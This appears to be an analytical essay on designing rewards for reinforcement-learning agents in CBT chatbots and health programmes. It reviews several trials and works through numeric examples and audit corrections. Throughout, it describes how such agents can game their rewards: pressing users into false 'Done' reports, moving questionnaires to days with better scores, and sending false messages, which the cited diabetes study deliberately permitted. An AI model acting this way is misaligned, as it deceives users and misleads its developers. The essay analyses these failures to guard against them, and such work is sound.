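A pilot trial with young American men taking HIV-prevention pills gives some support for accountability. In *Point-of-Care Urine Tenofovir Drug-Level Feedback Counseling Improves Long-Term Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Adherence*, some of the men had two short counselling sessions by video, each beginning with a urine test that showed whether the man had been taking his pills. The counsellor discussed the result and what was getting in the way, and helped him plan. These men's adherence improved compared with men who received usual care, which included neither the test nor the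 counselling, so the trial cannot show how much the test contributed.

The counsellors held the men accountable without relying on their honesty. Both counsellor and client could see the test result, so the man gained little by exaggerating, and they could move on to discussing his difficulties. A CBT chatbot can similarly check a thought record written in the chat. It cannot check whether a user did a breathing exercise, so if it makes her explain why she missed one, she can avoid explaining by lying.

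With such exercises, the chatbot can hold the user to her next plan instead of asking her to explain why she didn't follow the last one. If she answers "Meant to, but didn't", it can ask when she would like to try again and remind her then. She still has a commitment to keep, as she would have if she had falsely said she did the exercise last night.

If forgiving check-ins did reduce practice, honest answers might make up for it, but only if the developer has the chatbot change the exercise after a "no". Suppose practice fell from 40 evenings in 100 to 36. The changes would recover the loss if they led the user to practise on 4 of the 64 evenings she would otherwise skip. Nobody has measured how much practice would fall or how much of it the changes would recover.

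### What more "no" answers mean

Suppose developers replace the pressing check-in with the low-pressure one, and "done" entries fall from 66 in 100 evenings to 46. Users may have become more honest, or they may be practising less. Either change would produce the same log.

| After the redesign | Exercises done | False reports | "Done" entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users are much more honest and practise slightly more | 40 | 6 | 46 |
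| Users are somewhat more honest and practise less | 28 | 18 | 46 |
| Users are no more honest and have nearly stopped practising | 2 | 44 | 46 |

The third row is unlikely, but the second is plausible, and the reports cannot rule it out. It would mean that the redesign had reduced users' practice by about a quarter.

Voting researchers can usually avoid this problem. After the election, they randomly assign people to different questions, so actual turnout should be about the same in each group. They then assume that the question that gets more people to admit not voting is more accurate, because few voters say they didn't vote. Tsai found that only 8 of 32 studies of turnout over-reporting could check answers against official records.

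A chatbot could use the same logic, but only on a new user's first morning. If developers assigned new users to one of the two check-ins that morning, the wording could not have affected whether they had practised the night before, so any extra "no" answers would mostly reflect greater honesty. By the second morning, the first check-in may have changed how much users practised.

Checking reports against official records can also reveal an improvement that the reports alone would not. Hanmer, Banks and White told some Americans that researchers would check their answers about voting against public records, and then did so. In Tsai's account, this raised the share of all respondents who admitted not voting by only 6%, which could easily be chance. But among people who, according to the records, had not voted, false claims of voting were 31% less common. After the first morning, a chatbot's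 developers would need some measure of actual practice to tell whether a redesign had made users more honest.

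## Rewarding something other than the user's report

If an agent chooses the check-in messages and earns a point for every "Done", it will drift from gentler messages back to whichever ones get the most "Done" replies. Developers who want to keep the gentler check-in therefore have to change the reward too. Several health programmes have used reinforcement learning with other rewards, though most still relied on users' reports.

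### Agents that learned from what people reported

The programme most similar to a CBT chatbot is a telephone programme for American veterans with chronic back pain. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) sets out a plan to compare ten hour-long telephone sessions of CBT with a version in which an agent decides each week whether a patient needs an hour with the therapist, 15 minutes with the therapist or a recorded session.

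Patients wore a pedometer and answered an automated call every day. They used the telephone keypad to enter their step count, a score from 0 to 10 for how much they had practised their CBT skills, and a rating of how well they were functioning. The planned reward was the step count. The agent could use the practice score when choosing a session, but it was not rewarded for raising that score.

Piette and colleagues favour pedometers because people's own accounts of their activity contain random errors and social desirability bias. But patients still entered the step counts themselves, so someone who had walked 3,000 steps could enter 4,000. If she did so all week, her next goal would be 4,400, because the programme set each goal 10% above the previous week's average. She might also lose time with her therapist, since the agent moved patients who were doing well to shorter sessions.

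This agent chose sessions but did not write messages, so it had little opportunity to learn to press patients for higher numbers. It could still have learned to overrate recorded sessions if patients exaggerated more in weeks when no therapist went through the figures with them.

Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022) published the finished trial of 278 patients under the same title. Psychiatric News' *Artificial Intelligence May Help More Patients Access Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (2022) reports that patients did about as well with the agent as with standard telephone CBT. That is reassuring about the shorter sessions, but it is little evidence of how accurately patients entered their steps.

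Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022) relied more openly on users' word in *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*. They tested a virtual coach called Sam, which asked daily smokers to do small tasks to prepare for quitting, such as writing down and ranking their reasons. A few days later, Sam asked them to rate their effort from 0 to 10. The reward was −1 for a rating of 0, 0 for the average rating and 1 for a rating of 10. The average was about 5.5, so a smoker who had done nothing but claimed an 8 would have raised the reward from −1 to about 0.56.

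Sam had five ways of introducing a task, including citing experts, helping the smoker make a plan and using no persuasion at all. It chose at random in the first two sessions, and the researchers used the data from 516 people to train four algorithms of increasing complexity. The simplest picked the approach with the highest average reward, which was to appeal to the smoker's commitment. Sam would ask, for example, how the task matched the smoker's decision to quit. Such a question may make people try harder or make a low score more embarrassing to report, and either would raise the reward.

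The effects were small. Under the most successful algorithm, average effort rose by 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. The algorithms also stopped learning after the first two sessions, so they could not drift further towards whatever raised the scores.

Albers and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on what they reported, which removed one reason to exaggerate. But the chatbot, Sam, complimented people who reported a lot of effort, which gave them another reason. The researchers suggest adding more objective measures, but note that these may not be feasible for tasks such as posting a no-smoking rule where one will see it every day. They do not discuss whether persuasion could increase the effort people report without increasing the effort they make.

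The same question recurs in later work. In *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback*, smokers sometimes received a message from a human coach, and the researchers judged its effect by the effort that smokers then reported to the virtual coach. The message could make people work harder, or just make them more eager to look as if they had. *AI Applications for Chronic Condition Self-Management* describes a five-week pilot of MyBehaviorCBP, a system for people with chronic pain that based its recommendations on activity logs users filled in. The pilot's result was also self-reported, with its ten participants saying they walked 4.9 minutes more a day.

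*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that suggested coping challenges for mental well-being. Its reward was very close to a completion reward, because it was based on a yes or no for whether the user had completed each challenge. A penalty for repetition encouraged variety. The penalty would stop the program from assigning the same easy challenge every day, but if the "yes" comes from a tap, a false yes earns the same reward as a true one.

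### Agents that learned from sensors

Oralytics, a programme to improve tooth brushing, based its reward on sensor data from the toothbrush. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles received electric toothbrushes with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, an algorithm decided whether to send each person a prompt. The reward was based on the quality of the brushing that followed, adjusted for each prompt's effect on later days.

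*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) defines brushing quality as the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, and caps the result at 180. Without the cap, the algorithm could have increased its reward by getting people to brush for too long. The designers also considered measuring how evenly people brushed, but that reading was missing from about 18% of sessions in a pilot study, partly because people had to stand near the docking station. Rewarding evenness might therefore have led the algorithm to favour people who could easily brush near the station.

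False reports are hardly a problem here, because the reward contains no self-reports. The timing of prompts did rely on self-report, since the agent sent them shortly before each person's usual brushing times. Participants gave these times before the trial, and *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) notes that they stayed fixed throughout. An engineering fault spoiled the sensor records of seven participants, leaving 72 participants for analysis. Trella and colleagues used the remaining records to examine the algorithm's design, and planned a randomised controlled trial of the programme for 2025.

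*A Reinforcement Learning System to Encourage Physical Activity in Diabetes Patients* (Hochberg, Feraru and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent rewarded for walking measured by patients' phones. The study recruited 27 inactive patients with type 2 diabetes in Haifa for up to 26 weeks. Seven got the same reminder every week, and the other 20 got daily messages that the agent learned to choose for each patient. An app used the phone's sensor to record walks of at least ten minutes, and the reward was the next day's walking time divided by the current day's.

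Patients who received the learned messages gradually walked more, while those in the comparison group walked slightly less over time. Blood sugar also improved more in the group with daily messages. But the comparison group had only seven patients, and doctors could change patients' diet or medication during the study.

Two-thirds of the comparison patients who answered a questionnaire said they had become more active since joining, although their recorded walking had fallen. The app recorded nothing before they joined, so its data cannot show whether they over-reported or started walking more at once and then cut back. Hochberg and colleagues do not discuss whether patients might exaggerate or fake their walking.

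Measuring practice keeps users' false reports out of the reward, but the study also shows two problems that it does not prevent. First, a reward based on a ratio favours unsteady habits. Someone who walks 20 minutes every day produces a ratio of 1 each time, while someone who alternates between 10 and 30 minutes produces 3 and one-third, an average of 1.67, for the same amount of walking. Second, the agent can be rewarded for sending false messages. The message that most increased the next day's walking told patients that they were exercising more than the average person in their group, although no such groups existed. The researchers had deliberately let the agent send messages whether or not they were true.

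### How other rewards would treat the two styles

The running example shows how much the choice of reward matters. In 100 evenings, users do 40 exercises with gentle messages and 38 with pressing ones. Each row below gives the points an agent would earn.

| What earns points | Gentle messages | Pressing messages | Style the agent would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Done" entries | 46 | 66 | Pressing |
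| Exercises recorded by a perfect sensor | 40 | 38 | Gentle |
| Exercises supported by a playback log | 34.6 | 35.1 | Pressing, narrowly |
| Any answer, if everyone replies | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| Any answer, if half of the honest "no" answers to pressing messages become silence | 100 | 83 | Gentle |
| "Done" entries, minus 0.05 for each evening of pressing messages | 46 | 61 | Pressing |

The playback row assumes, as before, that the log misses 15% of real exercises and that users leave the track running for 10% of their false reports. Those errors are enough to make the agent choose pressing messages again. Pressing messages produce only two fewer real exercises than the other style but 22 more false reports, so the agent chooses them once users fake the playback for more than about 8% of false reports. A sensor reward works much better when faking takes as much effort as doing the exercise.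 For example, running a toothbrush for two minutes takes about as much effort as brushing.

Sensor-based rewards also favour exercises the sensor can detect, which matters if the agent chooses the exercises. Suppose a user completes half of the exercises she is assigned, whether the exercise is a twenty-minute walk or a conversation she has been dreading. If her phone records nine in ten of the walks and one in ten of the conversations, the agent earns an average of 0.45 points for assigning a walk and 0.05 for assigning a conversation. It will assign walks, even if the conversation would do her far more good. Oralytics avoided this problem because it dealt with only one behaviour. A CBT chatbot could avoid it by having a clinician or a fixed treatment plan choose the exercise and letting the agent decide only when to send the reminder.

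### Equal points for "Done" and "Not this time"

If "Done" and "no" each earn one point, the agent gains nothing by getting a user to change an honest "no" to a false "Done". It loses points when pressure makes users stop answering, which is why gentle messages score highest in one row of the table.

If everyone answers, rewarding "Not this time", but less than "Done", does not lead the agent to choose gentle messages. If an honest "no" earns *w* points, gentle messages earn 46 + 54*w* and pressing messages earn 66 + 34*w*, so gentle messages earn more only if *w* is greater than 1. Half a point would narrow the gap from 20 points to ten without changing the agent's choice. However, if half of the honest "no" answers to pressing messages became silence, any *w* above about 0.54 would make gentle messages earn more.

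Equal points remove the agent's incentive to encourage practice. It can score well by asking when users will tap anything to clear the screen, or by giving only trivial exercises that nobody minds being asked about. Equal points therefore suit an agent that decides how to ask about past exercises better than one that decides how to help users with upcoming ones.

### Symptoms and later use of the skill

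Rewarding symptom change seems closer to the purpose of therapy, but symptom scores usually come from questionnaires, which are also self-reports. A user who wants to please the chatbot can understate her anxiety as easily as she can falsely log a breathing exercise.

The reward also arrives late and depends on much besides the exercise. Albers and colleagues based their reward on effort rather than on success in quitting because it can take months or years to learn whether a smoker has quit for good. Something unrelated, such as a cancer diagnosis, can also change the result.

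In the earlier example, users who practised improved by 6 points on a symptom scale and the others by 2, so average improvement would differ by 0.08 points between the two styles. If individual results had a standard deviation of 6 points, researchers would need about 88,000 users per style to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An agent can raise its score more easily in other ways. If people rate themselves one point better on Saturdays than on Mondays, moving the final questionnaire to a Saturday raises the score twelve times as much as switching to gentle messages. The score also rises if users who are getting worse leave before the final questionnaire. Developers can fix the dates in advance and count missing users as unimproved, though that count would be wrong for users who leave because they feel better.

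A test of later skill measures the user's performance directly instead of relying on her report. A month after the last thought record, the chatbot could describe a new upsetting situation and ask the user to find a more balanced thought without help. An agent could still raise the scores by rehearsing very similar situations with her beforehand or by hinting at the answer. A user may also do well on an invented case but never use the skill when she is upset. If the agent has sent messages on 30 evenings, a single test score cannot show which of them helped.

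The closest existing example is the reward used in *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies*. Its model credits smokers with competencies that experts consider useful for quitting, such as practical skills. After collecting data from 542 daily smokers, the researchers simulated the full system and found that smokers could build 91% of these competencies in five sessions. But according to Albers, de Groot and colleagues, the reward depended on how much effort smokers spent on each activity and how much that activity contributes to each competency. If a smoker overstates her effort, the model will credit her with skills she has not learned.

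### Limits on pressure

Developers can also keep the existing reward and add a penalty for pressuring users. *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change* (Mandyam, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm whose reward combines each user's goals and preferences, which can include a penalty for too many notifications. One user might want to practise three evenings a week with a single reminder, while another might want a daily nudge. The researchers tested the method only in simulations, which assumed that the algorithm could observe outcomes such as step counts.

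A penalty has to be large to change the agent's choice. In the running example, pressing messages earn 0.20 extra points an evening from the average user, 0.30 from a user who practises one evening in ten, and 0.35 from one who never practises. But a penalty above 0.35 would also rule out a stronger reminder that raised real practice by 20 percentage points. If the penalty depended only on the number of messages, the agent could replace three short reminders with one that made the user feel guilty.

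A fixed rule is simpler. The developers could allow one reminder an evening, ban any mention of streaks or disappointment, and approve every message themselves. This would reduce the damage, but an agent rewarded for completion would still choose whichever approved message produces the most "done" entries, true or false.

### Correcting the log with an audit

An audit lets developers keep using the log, which is inexpensive and covers every user, while checking only a small part of it. They draw a random sample of "done" entries for each style and compare them with measured practice. Checking only suspicious entries would make the log look less accurate than it is.

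Suppose the check is accurate. In the running example, it would find that about 87% of "done" entries are real under gentle messages and 58% under pressing ones. The developers then multiply reported completion by these shares:

gentle: .46 × .87 = .40

pressing: .66 × .58 = .38

The corrected reward is higher for gentle messages. It matches actual practice exactly, because the example assumes that users log every exercise they do. If some users forget, the developers must also audit a sample of the evenings with no logged exercise.

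A small audit can show that the two logs differ in quality. With 50 audited entries per style, a standard test would detect the difference between 13% and 42% false entries more than 90% of the time. Finding out which style produces more practice requires far more data, because distinguishing a practice rate of .40 from one of .38 takes about 9,300 observed evenings per style.

The correction has part of the same problem. With 50 audits per style, the estimate for pressing messages would typically be off by four or five percentage points, more than twice the difference in actual completion between the styles. Even if the log were large enough to measure reported completion almost exactly, the corrected figures would rank gentle messages first only about two times in three. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require roughly 2,600 audits per style.

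Most developers may still find the small audit more useful. It would show that most of the 20-point lead for pressing messages comes from false entries, and that any remaining difference in how much users practise is too small to detect with so few audits. Developers could then choose gentle messages because the log is more accurate and users have less to hide, without waiting for thousands of audits.

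The correction is only as reliable as the check used to audit entries. If the developers used the playback log described above, the agent would go back to pressing users.

### Why one audit is not enough

The shares of 87% and 58% describe the messages in use during the audit. Rewarding the agent for corrected completion favors messages for which the old correction overestimates completion.

Suppose the agent tries an even pushier style. Users now practise on only 36% of evenings and falsely log 65% of the others, so the log shows about 78 "done" entries in 100 evenings. Multiplying by 58%, the old share of entries that were real, gives an estimate of 45 exercises, more than the 40 credited to gentle messages. The agent will switch to the new style, although users are practising less than before. A new audit would find that only 46% of the entries are real and would lower the estimate to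 36.

Developers therefore have to keep auditing at random as long as the agent is learning. If the agent is a bandit that chooses between a few prewritten messages, they can estimate a separate share for each message. A language model may never write the same message twice, so developers would have to group similar messages, and the agent could learn to send the most misleading ones in each group.

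An average correction can also fail for particular users, such as someone who practises one evening in ten with gentle messages and slightly less often with pressing ones.

| Out of 100 evenings | Gentle messages | Pressing messages |
|---|---|---|
| "Done" entries | 19 | 49 |
| Exercises credited after the average correction | 17 | 28 |
| Exercises she really does | 10 | 8 |

An agent that adapts to each user would still send her pressing messages. To prevent this, the developers would need to audit people who practise often separately from those who rarely do, and the second group may be the least willing to wear a sensor. If only willing users take part, the audit will probably overstate how many of the logged exercises were done. Users may also take more care over entries they know might be audited than over those nobody will check.

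### Exercises an audit cannot reach

Some exercises, such as questioning an anxious thought or having a dreaded conversation, leave little or no evidence to check the user's report against. Developers could apply the share of true reports from an exercise they can check, but people may lie more, or less, about a frightening conversation than about five minutes of breathing. If developers leave these reports uncorrected, each "done" entry counts in full, while one for breathing under pressing messages counts for 0.58, so an agent that chooses exercises will assign more of the ones nobody can check. If developers count the reports as zero, the agent will stop assigning these exercises, and the user will lose some of those closest to her difficulties.

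It is safer to keep these exercises out of the agent's reward. The treatment plan can still include them, and the chatbot can ask about them in fixed, low-pressure wording and use the answers only to adjust the next exercise.
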